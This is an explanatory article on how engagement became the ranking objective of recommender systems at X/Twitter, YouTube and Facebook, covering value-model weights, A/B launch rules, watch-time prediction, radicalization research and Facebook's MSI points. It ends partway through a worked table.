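# Engagement as the Objective of Recommender Systems: How It Was Chosen, Contested and Changed

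## How an objective becomes a ranked feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed or the products on a shop's front page. These services hold far more items than anyone could look through, so they need a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule on a social network is to show posts from followed accounts, newest first, which is called a chronological feed. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed instead. Their software predicts how the user will respond to each item and puts the items with the best predicted response at the top.

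The system's objective, the quantity its builders have chosen to maximize, determines which response counts as best. On most commercial platforms that quantity is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The same mathematics could instead rank a feed by the chance that a user will later call a post worth reading, if someone collected the data to predict it.

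### Gathering candidates and predicting responses

X, called Twitter until 2023, has published more of its ranking code than its competitors have, so it offers the clearest view of how a feed is built. When Twitter first released code, in March 2023, it described how it assembled the For You timeline, the app's default feed. Users were then posting about 500 million tweets a day. For each request, the software picked out roughly 1,500 candidates, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user didn't. It found the second half partly by following chains of engagement, such as recent likes by people the user followed, and partly by grouping users and posts into about 145,000 communities and looking for posts that were popular in the user's own. A post that isn't selected at this stage cannot appear in the feed, even if it would have scored highly.

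A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement with each candidate, including likes, retweets and replies. Next, Twitter applied filters and balancing rules, and finally mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. It ran the whole sequence about five billion times a day, in under 1.5 seconds on average. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found much the same sequence in the code X released in 2025, with about 1,700 candidates and filters both before and after the ranking.

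The network gets its estimates from records of past behaviour. Each time the service shows someone a post, it logs what that person did. The log becomes a row of training data containing many facts about the user, the author and the post, and a yes or no for each action. In the usual method, the penalty for an estimate is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the estimated chance of a reply is 4%, the penalty is 3.2 if the user replies and 0.04 if the user does not. Over a very large number of rows, estimates that match the true frequencies have the lowest total penalty.

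An objective first enters the system through the choice of those yes-or-no columns. Twitter said it trained its network for "positive engagement". Each of the ten outputs was the probability of an action in the app, and none predicted how a reader would answer a question, such as whether the post had been worth the time spent on it.

### The value model

Ten probabilities per post do not yet give an order. To sort the posts, the system has to turn each set of ten into one number, and it does so with a value model, a formula that combines the predicted actions into a score:

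S(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item and n is the number of actions that the network predicts. pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that user u will take action k on seeing item i. The weight wₖ is the number of points that action k is worth, and it can be negative. The score S is the sum of weight times predicted probability over all the actions. The feed shows items from the highest score to the lowest. Only the ratios between the weights affect this order, since doubling every weight just doubles every score.

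*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) separates the two parts of this formula. Predictions of how users will react can be checked against data, but how much each reaction is worth is a judgement the platform has to make, and behavioural data cannot settle it. Facebook made such a judgement when it assigned points to each kind of interaction, and YouTube did so when it chose to predict minutes watched, as it did for a long period.

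According to Li and Gao, the weights that Twitter published in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 have the same values for a repost (the new name for a retweet) and a like, but 5 for a reply, so comparing the two sets shows the effect of the reply weight. The table applies the published weights to invented probabilities for two posts. Post A is a provocation that a few people will want to answer, and Post B is a pleasant photograph that many will like but hardly anyone will discuss.

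| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| Post B | 1% | 5% | 40% | 0.385 | 0.300 |

Under the 2023 weights, predicted replies alone add 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.54 to post A's score, and it ranks above post B. With a reply weight of 5, they add only 0.20, and post B ranks higher. The order switches at a reply weight of about 7.2. The forecasts, the user and the posts are the same in both columns, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the reply weight.

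Something similar happened at X. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to a study of anger-provoking posts in the feed. The study found that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to carry disproportionate weight, according to Slashdot's summary, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies. He said the reply predictor contributed most to such posts, because angry replies led the system to show people more of them. He described raising the value of predicted replies to friends' posts as the remedy.

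The formula's additive form is also a choice. In a weighted sum, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. With the 2023 weights, 27 percentage points of extra like probability make up for one missing point of reply probability. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources, whose posts draw more of their engagement from one-click reactions. Among tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility tweets and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. They then rebuilt the ranking system in a simulation and tried other formulas. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. They had more success with a threshold that held down a post's score until the system predicted enough replies and quotes.

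Their evidence comes from a simulation and depends on treating a reply as a sign of reflection. The angry replies Bier describes would also pass the threshold. The probability of a reply doesn't indicate what the reply will say, so someone would have to train a model to predict that separately.

### After the sum

Platforms usually adjust the score from the value model. In its 2023 code, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this does not necessarily multiply their audience by the same amount, because the effect on reach depends on the user, the post and the feedback between users and the ranking. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, lists later adjustments of the same type. A second post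 by the same account keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%.

Under that last rule, if the viewer follows the author of post A but not the author of post B, B's score falls from 0.300 to 0.225, and A, at 0.235, ranks first again.

JOPR also found the change for friends that Bier had mentioned. When the viewer and author follow each other, original posts get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. Bier called this a "15x boost", but on this reading the weight rises by 15, to four times its usual value. Post A would score 0.835 if it came from a friend.

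### What X has disclosed about its weights

Twitter published the 2023 weights in a separate file from the main code because, Narayanan explained, the company adjusts them often and so stores them apart from the program. It revised the file soon after the release. He considered the formula the most important part of the disclosure, and the first of its kind from a major platform. Twitter kept the trained models and the data behind them private to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. An analysis from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics mistakenly equated a reply with 27 retweets. The weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, which made a reply worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes.

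The 2025 release had no such figures. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code until they reached something they could read or something the release did not include. They recorded 13 dead ends, meaning models, services, lists or settings that the running code needs but the public does not have. Ranking weights, thresholds and experiment settings were all missing. For some components, the release showed the logic but not the live values. For example, the discount on posts from unfollowed accounts had a default of 0.75, but X could override it in production, so an auditor could not tell what discount X applied.

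In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to release new code within seven days and every four weeks after that, PPC Land (2026) reported. This code also contained the weighted sum, with constants such as REPLY_WEIGHT. The company left out the module that held their values, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) did not think the release was useful for understanding the platform.

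In August 2026, X published the parameters that weight different signals, along with its filters and much of its core ranking system, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The codebase was 10 to 15 times larger than before. Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by a Business Insider reporter, listed the main weights. Copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, a quote or a share by private message 5, and following the author 4. The negative weights are much larger: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post.

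JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Readers who divided 234 by 0.5 were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. If the predicted chance that the viewer will report post A is one in a thousand, the post loses 0.234 points, nearly all of its 0.235. A weight is only a rough guide to how much the company cares about an action, because part of it corrects for how rarely people take that action.

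The August release goes well beyond the earlier ones, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Bekavac and Mayer note this limit for code releases in general.

### Tests and the decision to launch

Platforms use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. A team changes a weight, a filter or the size of a button, or adds a new prediction, then gives the changed version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Because only chance decides who is in which group, a difference in average behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the change. After one or more weeks, the team checks the company's chosen metrics. The change goes to everyone if those metrics have risen, or if the most important one has risen and no protected metric has fallen.

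This launch rule is a second value model that can override changes to the first. Suppose a team cuts the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 because it wants a calmer feed. In the test, users write fewer replies and spend slightly less time in the app. If the rule accepts no loss of engagement, the company rejects the change. Over many tests, such a rule shifts the product towards engagement, even if nobody set out to increase it.

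So the objective is set in three places: the training target (the actions that the model learns to predict), the weights, and the launch rule. A reform that changes only one of them may achieve little. A platform can give a new weight only to something its models already predict, and it will keep that weight only if the effects are acceptable under the launch rule. The code that X has released mostly concerns the training target and the weights. Launch rules are set largely in meetings and internal documents, which a code audit doesn't cover.

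Tests can also detect smaller effects in some metrics than in others. In a hypothetical test with a million users in each group, daily time in the app varies between users with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about two and a half seconds, so an effect of six seconds a day would be statistically significant. If 1,000 people in each group answer a survey question on whether they are satisfied, and about half say yes, the company could detect only a difference of more than four percentage points. A change that adds six seconds a day but makes 2% of users unhappy with the service would therefore most likely look like a success.

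A short test also tends to miss two other kinds of effect. Some are slow, such as a gradual loss of interest that shows up months later in retention, the share of people still using the service. Others reach both groups at once. If a creator starts writing angrier posts because they spread further, people in both groups can see them, so comparing the groups will miss most of the effect.

### Why engagement, and what it stands in for

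A platform cannot directly observe whether a post was good for the person who read it, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Engagement has practical advantages as a proxy, which partly explain why platforms rely on it. It is plentiful, because users produce it each time they open the app, and even scrolling past a post is a data point. Collecting it takes almost no extra work, because the service has to process the clicks anyway. It also arrives within seconds, so a model can learn from this morning's behaviour by the afternoon.

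Engagement is also closely tied to revenue. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. It concludes that such feeds benefit advertisers first and users second. Services funded by advertising do have this incentive, since each extra minute of use makes room for more advertisements. It is harder to establish that advertisers benefit before users do, because a service that bores its users soon has no attention to sell.

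A better argument for engagement than convenience is that it reflects revealed preference, which is what a person is taken to want because of what they did. Someone who watches cookery videos every evening has given evidence of liking them by spending time on them, without the vanity that can colour an answer to a questionnaire. Revealed preference often agrees with stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter reported that its metrics and user surveys both showed people were more satisfied when the timeline put the best tweets first. It added that they had more conversations and were more likely to come back. Twitter was describing its own product and gave no figures, but the result is plausible because a newest-first feed buries a close friend's news under whatever a busier account has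 posted since.

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. When a feed is ranked by a good proxy, the proxy can become less accurate in two ways.

One is pure selection. Suppose that predicted engagement equals an item's real value to the user plus an unrelated error, such as a misleading headline that earns clicks, and that both are normally distributed across items with the same variance. Predicted engagement is then a decent guide to the value of an item picked at random, but the system picks the top few out of 1,500. Those items have high value, a large error or both, and on average half of their lead in predicted engagement over the average item is error. Searching more candidates raises both the average value and the average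 error of the items selected.

The other is adaptation: authors learn what the formula rewards and supply it, which weakens the link between the measure and quality. After X published its weights in August 2026, Social Media Today told its readers, who work in marketing, that the best way to extend a post's reach was to optimise for re-sharing. A copied link had presumably been a fair sign that someone found a post worth passing on, but it becomes a poorer sign once professionals write posts to get links copied. Narayanan, in his essay on the 2023 release, accepted that publication makes such gaming possible but did not think this justified secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and design rankings that resist it.

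The kind of behaviour a platform counts also matters. The 2023 formula appeared to leave out dwell time, the seconds a user pauses on a post, and Narayanan approved of this omission. People pause on things they would never endorse, and a system that rewards pausing will show them more such things. By August 2026 X's formula included dwell time, at 0.004 points a second on JOPR's reading. At that rate, about two minutes of predicted dwell time add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

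### The people on whom the choice falls

The formula uses predictions of users' behaviour only, each for one user and one post. Creators, the people and organisations that make the items, depend on the resulting ranking for their audience and often for their income. A change to a weight can cut a creator's reach overnight even if their work stays the same. Some rules apply only to certain creators. Besides the 2023 multiplier for subscribers, JOPR describes a rule in the 2026 code that can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, so that newcomers have some chance of being seen.

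Advertisers provide most of the funding, and their interests also affect the feed after posts are scored. According to JOPR, X's default program for placing advertisements separates brand-safe posts from the others and can reorder the ranked feed so that no advertisement appears next to unsuitable material.

The formula has no term for people who never use the service. If pupils spread a false story about a teacher, or a rumour decides a town's election, the teacher or the town may suffer much of the harm from a successful post. Non-users produce no clicks for a model to learn from, cannot tap "not interested", and are not included in A/B tests. Their interests affect the ranking only if someone adds them by other means. JOPR found one instance in X's code, a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, with a comment above it quoting the Brazilian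 statute.

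## How YouTube moved from views to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube has changed the objective of its recommendations twice since 2011. At first it maximized views. In March 2012 it switched to watch time, the minutes that users spend watching, and over the following years it added measures of whether viewers were satisfied. Most of what outsiders know about the first change, including the motives for it, comes from Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who argued for it.

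### Why views failed

Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. That year the company launched a machine-learning system whose objective was the number of videos viewed, and views rose quickly. The team then looked at individual sessions and found that some with many views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In an interview with Tandon for the magazine Businessworld, Goodrow described a user who had searched for a boxing match. The top result had a thumbnail of the fight, but the video showed someone talking about it. The user clicked on four videos before reaching the real footage, and the system counted every click as a success.

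Viewers decide whether to click based on a video's title and thumbnail, before seeing any of the video. If the objective is views, a misleading title or thumbnail therefore helps twice, because it attracts the first click and the disappointed viewer soon clicks on something else.

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email titled "Watch time, and only watch time". He describes it in *Stretch*, a chapter of *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book on goal-setting by the investor John Doerr. He argued that people's time is scarce, so minutes spent on a video are better evidence of its value than a click. He also expected more viewing to attract more advertising, which would attract more creators and so more viewers.

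Colleagues had serious objections to the switch from views to watch time. Google's search engine was designed to send people to other sites as fast as possible, and some of its staff thought that trying to keep people on a site was close to heresy. Another objection was that creators followed their view counts. The change would also cost money at first, because YouTube showed advertisements only before videos, so people starting fewer videos would see fewer advertisements.

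Goodrow answered the search engineers with a made-up example in which someone asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie the tie at the end. The search engineers would put the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one. He said viewers were "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of the long video, or even two, than all of the short one.

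That goes well beyond the boxing example, where the team had evidence that views were a bad proxy because users kept abandoning the videos they clicked. In the bow-tie example, Goodrow simply equates minutes watched with happiness, so a one-minute video can never count for more than one minute, however useful it is. He did allow that people who wanted only the instructions would pick the short video, but they can do so only if the ranking still shows it to them.

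### The switch and the billion-hour goal

After six months of argument Goodrow won, and the new ranking went live on 15 March 2012. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Goodrow recalled alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and that watch time was rising. Some creators called to say the site must be broken. One, who had left his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, said he could no longer pay his mortgage. Some executives objected too, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. The report put the fall in clicks at nearly 20% and attributed part of it to people watching each video for longer.

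In the blog post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that its suggestions now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on later videos. It said that neither shortening a video to raise its completion rate nor padding it out would help. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and added that it created more chances to earn revenue.

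In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that optimistic forecasts had been for 400 million hours. Mehrotra made the target seem less absurd by pointing out that it was under 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

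The watch-time goal governed launches as well as ranking. Goodrow says in *Stretch* that once it was in place, the company never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time, and that changes that threatened growth needed internal agreement first. His engineers looked for watch-time gains as small as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found around 150. Even at 0.2% each, these would together have raised watch time by about 35%.

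YouTube did accept some losses in watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time in the affected group had fallen by half a percent, but after three months it had recovered and grown. A team that followed a strict launch rule and ended its test at three weeks would have dropped a change that eventually increased watch time.

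Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, kept the billion-hour goal. She described it as a religion at YouTube and worried that it could do harm if it wasn't managed carefully. Goodrow told Mehrotra that he would resign if YouTube missed it. YouTube reached the goal in the autumn of 2016. In *You know what's cool?*, a post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow presented the billion hours as a measure of viewers' enjoyment.

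### Predicting minutes with a click model

Ranking by watch time requires predicting how many minutes a user will watch each suggested video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how Google's engineers adapted a model originally meant for predicting clicks to do this.

YouTube's engineers started with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. It works with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Each suggestion YouTube shows a viewer becomes a training example marked "clicked" or "not clicked". Ordinary logistic regression counts every example once. The engineers instead counted each clicked example once for every minute the viewer then watched, and each ignored suggestion once. A ten-minute view therefore has ten times the weight of a one-minute view in training.

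Suppose that YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each, to similar viewers. The figures are invented.

| | Clicks | Average minutes per click | Ordinary odds of a click | Weighted odds | Actual minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video | 60 | 0.5 | 60 ÷ 940 = 0.064 | 30 ÷ 940 = 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Honest video | 20 | 5 | 20 ÷ 980 = 0.020 | 100 ÷ 980 = 0.102 | 0.100 |

Ranked by clicks, the misleading video wins three to one. Under the weighting, its 60 clicks add up to 30 minutes and the honest video's 20 clicks to 100, so the order reverses. The weighted odds also come out close to the last column, the average minutes that one showing produces. In general, if N is the number of showings, k the number of clicks and Tᵢ the minutes watched after click i, then

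weighted odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k) = (average minutes per showing) × 1 / (1 − p)

where p = k/N is the share of showings that lead to a click. When p is small, the last factor is nearly 1 and the odds can stand in for expected watch time. The model learns the logarithm of the odds, so the live system only has to apply the exponential function to its output to get minutes.

The shortcut overestimates watch time when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post with a full derivation, tested it on simulated data. With one click per 1,000 showings, the true average and the estimate were both 0.0582. With clicks on half of all showings, the true average was 6.3 and the estimate was 12.6. The error also favours videos that attract clicks. A video that half of viewers click and watch for one minute yields 0.5 minutes per showing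 but scores 1.0. A video that 10% click and watch for eight minutes yields 0.8 minutes but scores only 0.89, so the video with less watch time per showing ranks first. YouTube could rely on the method because viewers ignore most of the thumbnails they see.

Other companies adopted the idea. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes weighting log loss by viewing time as common, and proposes a different loss function that raised viewing time and revenue in its own A/B test.

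The 2016 method predicts watch time for the suggested video alone, whereas YouTube had described to creators a measure covering the whole session. Neither measure distinguishes minutes viewers were glad to have spent from minutes they regretted. At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Covington how engineers chose what to aim for. He called it "kind of a product decision," explaining that the product division named a metric and the engineers increased it. Mark Bergen reported the exchange in his Bloomberg investigation, *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019).

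### Adding satisfaction

In Doerr's book, Wojcicki illustrates the problem by asking which of two videos makes someone happier if they watch each for ten minutes. She says YouTube began to include satisfaction in its recommendations as early as 2015. Company spokeswomen later described a 2016 change to "focus on satisfaction" and a metric called "responsibility" in use since 2017. These may be stages of one effort, but YouTube has not released enough detail to tell.

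YouTube's measures of satisfaction included shares, likes, dislikes and surveys shown after videos. By 2019 YouTube said it was receiving millions of survey responses a week. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Goodrow explained that viewers rated a video from one to five stars and that only four or five stars counted as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. Survey answers, a form of stated preference, could then help rank videos for everyone.

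*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a ranker that made separate predictions of engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and of satisfaction, such as likes. Because the two can conflict, a single shared network may learn one at the expense of the other. The ranker therefore had a set of smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction used its own mixture of them. A value model then combined the predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. The paper does not define the exact objective, as Elfrink (2019) pointed out in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, so readers cannot tell how much a like counted relative to a minute of watching.

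The researchers also corrected for each video's position in the list of suggestions. Viewers tend to click the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on their clicks comes to favour the videos it had already placed there. The correction significantly raised engagement in a live test, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *YouTube is Experimenting With Ways To Make Its Algorithm Even More Addictive*. That headline suggests some readers saw a better-trained ranker mainly as a more effective way to hold people's attention.

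Bergen and Shaw (2019), citing unnamed sources, reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube also had two new company-wide metrics by 2019. One counted all time on the site, including time spent on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than hold attention, but the company had not decided how to calculate it. Both affected recommendations, search results, advertising and creators' pay. YouTube declined to comment on the metrics or to say whether it had stopped using plain watch time.

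Better surveys of viewers would still not measure how videos affect the people they attack. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. The people who watch such a channel have mostly chosen it and approve of it, so their satisfaction is real. Groups can also manipulate ratings, as YouTube found when crowds disliked its own review of 2018 in protest at its policies.

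YouTube still uses a mixture of signals. Its Help page lists watch and search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, "not interested" feedback and satisfaction surveys, according to *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a page by OutlierKit, which sells tools to creators. YouTube has never published the weights it gives these signals.

### The critics and YouTube's replies

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, worked on YouTube's recommendations from 2010 and became their best-known critic. In the WIRED opinion piece *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*, he wrote that one of his main tasks had been to increase the time people spent on the site, which seemed harmless then. He came to believe that this objective favoured conspiracy theories, as he told VICE News in *How YouTube’s algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*. He reasoned that people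 who distrust other media spend more time on YouTube, so a system that maximizes time there benefits from videos that encourage this distrust. Recommendations accounted for 700 million of the billion hours watched each day, according to WBUR (2019), so even a slight bias in them would affect a great deal of viewing.

Chaslot built a tool, AlgoTransparency, to track what YouTube recommended. He found the results overwhelmingly contentious and inflammatory, according to Ingram in the Columbia Journalism Review. Such a tool can show that the system promotes a video, but not how many people watched because of the promotion or who they were.

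Bergen's investigation looked at the company's decisions instead. He spoke to more than twenty current and recent staff, most of whom would not be named. They described executives who were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings for fear of reducing engagement. Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer who spoke on the record, had proposed before he left in 2016 that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but stop recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea. In early 2018 an employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose movement on the American far right, into an experimental category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing this.

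Bergen also reported on Project Bean, a plan to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even on videos without advertisements. The plan would have applied the engagement objective to pay as well as ranking. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected it in 2017, partly because he thought it could make filter bubbles worse, according to two people familiar with the discussion. Another source said he rejected it because it would overcomplicate payments.

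YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. It said it had spent the previous two years on its content problems, had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018, and had increased the number of people working on content issues across Google to 10,000. A spokeswoman said that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform", which Gizmodo disputed in *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well*. In January 2019 the company adopted what was essentially Zunger's proposal, leaving "borderline" videos up but no longer recommending them. That December it said that the time viewers in the United States spent on such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%. Outsiders could not check this figure, because YouTube alone decided which videos were borderline.

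### Do recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos?

Critics often claimed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos, which is a stronger claim than that it recommended bad ones. Several groups of researchers have tested this stronger claim, using methods that differ in what they can detect.

The early evidence came from public comments. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) collected over 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels from milder critics of progressive politics to the openly white-nationalist alt-right. Commenters moved from the milder channels towards the more extreme ones, and many who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. The researchers also examined more than two million recommendations from mid-2019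 and found that alt-right videos could be reached only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. The comments are good evidence that people moved, but they are not enough to tell whether the ranking, a friend or a growing interest was the cause.

*Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans, on YouTube and elsewhere on the web, from January 2016 to December 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube. They also tended to visit similar material on other websites, which suggests that they brought the interest with them. The study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing. Because the data cover the years when Chaslot and Bergen's sources were most worried, this is the most important evidence against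 the strong claim that recommendations did. However, the records include only the pages people visited, not the recommendations they ignored.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) closed that gap for a later period. For *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, 1,181 Americans in 2020 installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube suggested. About 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended videos from these channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

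Automated accounts let researchers hold the viewer's choices fixed. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts on videos of different political leanings, then had them follow YouTube's recommendations. The recommendations matched each account's politics, increasingly so for right-leaning accounts, but did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed more of them. The share from channels the researchers classed as problematic, including conspiracy and QAnon channels, did grow. It never exceeded 2.5%, but 36.1% of the accounts were recommended at least one video from such a channel.

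People search, subscribe and ignore most of what they see on YouTube, so bots that always follow suggestions don't behave like them. In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore used "counterfactual bots", which first watched videos from a real user's history so that YouTube would treat them as that user. One bot then kept watching what the user had actually watched, while others followed a fixed rule, such as picking from the sidebar. The difference between them estimates the effect of the user's own choices. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations saw less partisan material than the real users had chosen, and the gap was widest for users who watched the most partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar adjusted within about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer.

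Together, these studies are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists. They are weaker evidence about the old watch-time ranker, because the two 2023 studies and the 2024 study examined the system after the January 2019 change. Chen's and Hosseinmardi's teams both acknowledge that this change may explain their results. Researchers have comments and browsing records from the earlier years but no comparable experiment, and they cannot run one now because YouTube has replaced that ranker.

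People can also watch a video without being persuaded by it. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site they had built, giving some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views. The exposure was short, so the experiments don't show what years of such viewing might do.

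## How Facebook put a number on each kind of interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked feed that users see when they open the app, would give more weight to contact between people. It adopted a new metric for this, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave each kind of interaction a fixed number of points. Facebook did not publish the points, but outsiders know them from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the press.

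### The decline and the promise

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all fell during 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed this. In a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz described internal memos in which staff worried that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined". Its teams thought video and other professional content, which had displaced posts by ordinary people, was probably part of the reason.

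Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said publicly that the change was meant to improve people's wellbeing. He said research had found that watching videos passively was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the remaining time would be more valuable. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained how the change would work. Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. Pages, the public profiles of publishers and businesses, would lose reach, especially if people rarely reacted to or commented on their posts. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

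Concern for users and concern for the business can go together. An employee in an internal training video gave both as reasons, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two aims conflict when a post starts a bitter argument. Such an argument doesn't make people feel better, but it counted as a success under the points Facebook chose because it produced more comments.

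### The points and the multiplier

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, lists the points Facebook assigned to interactions in the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Comments, messages and reshares were significant if they had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A share or message also qualified if it included a photo or video. Metz reports 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP.

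Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

MSI was both a goal for the News Feed team and a basis for ranking. Staff counted actual interactions to see whether a change had worked, and the ranking software predicted interactions to decide which posts to show. In the value model described earlier, the points therefore influenced both the weights and the launch rule. MSI still measured engagement, since it counted only recorded behaviour, but it moved the emphasis from time spent to comments, reactions and reshares.

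The table applies the points to invented figures for a photograph of a new puppy and an article attacking immigrants, each shown to 1,000 people.

| Interaction | Points each | Puppy photo: number | Puppy photo: points | Article: number | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
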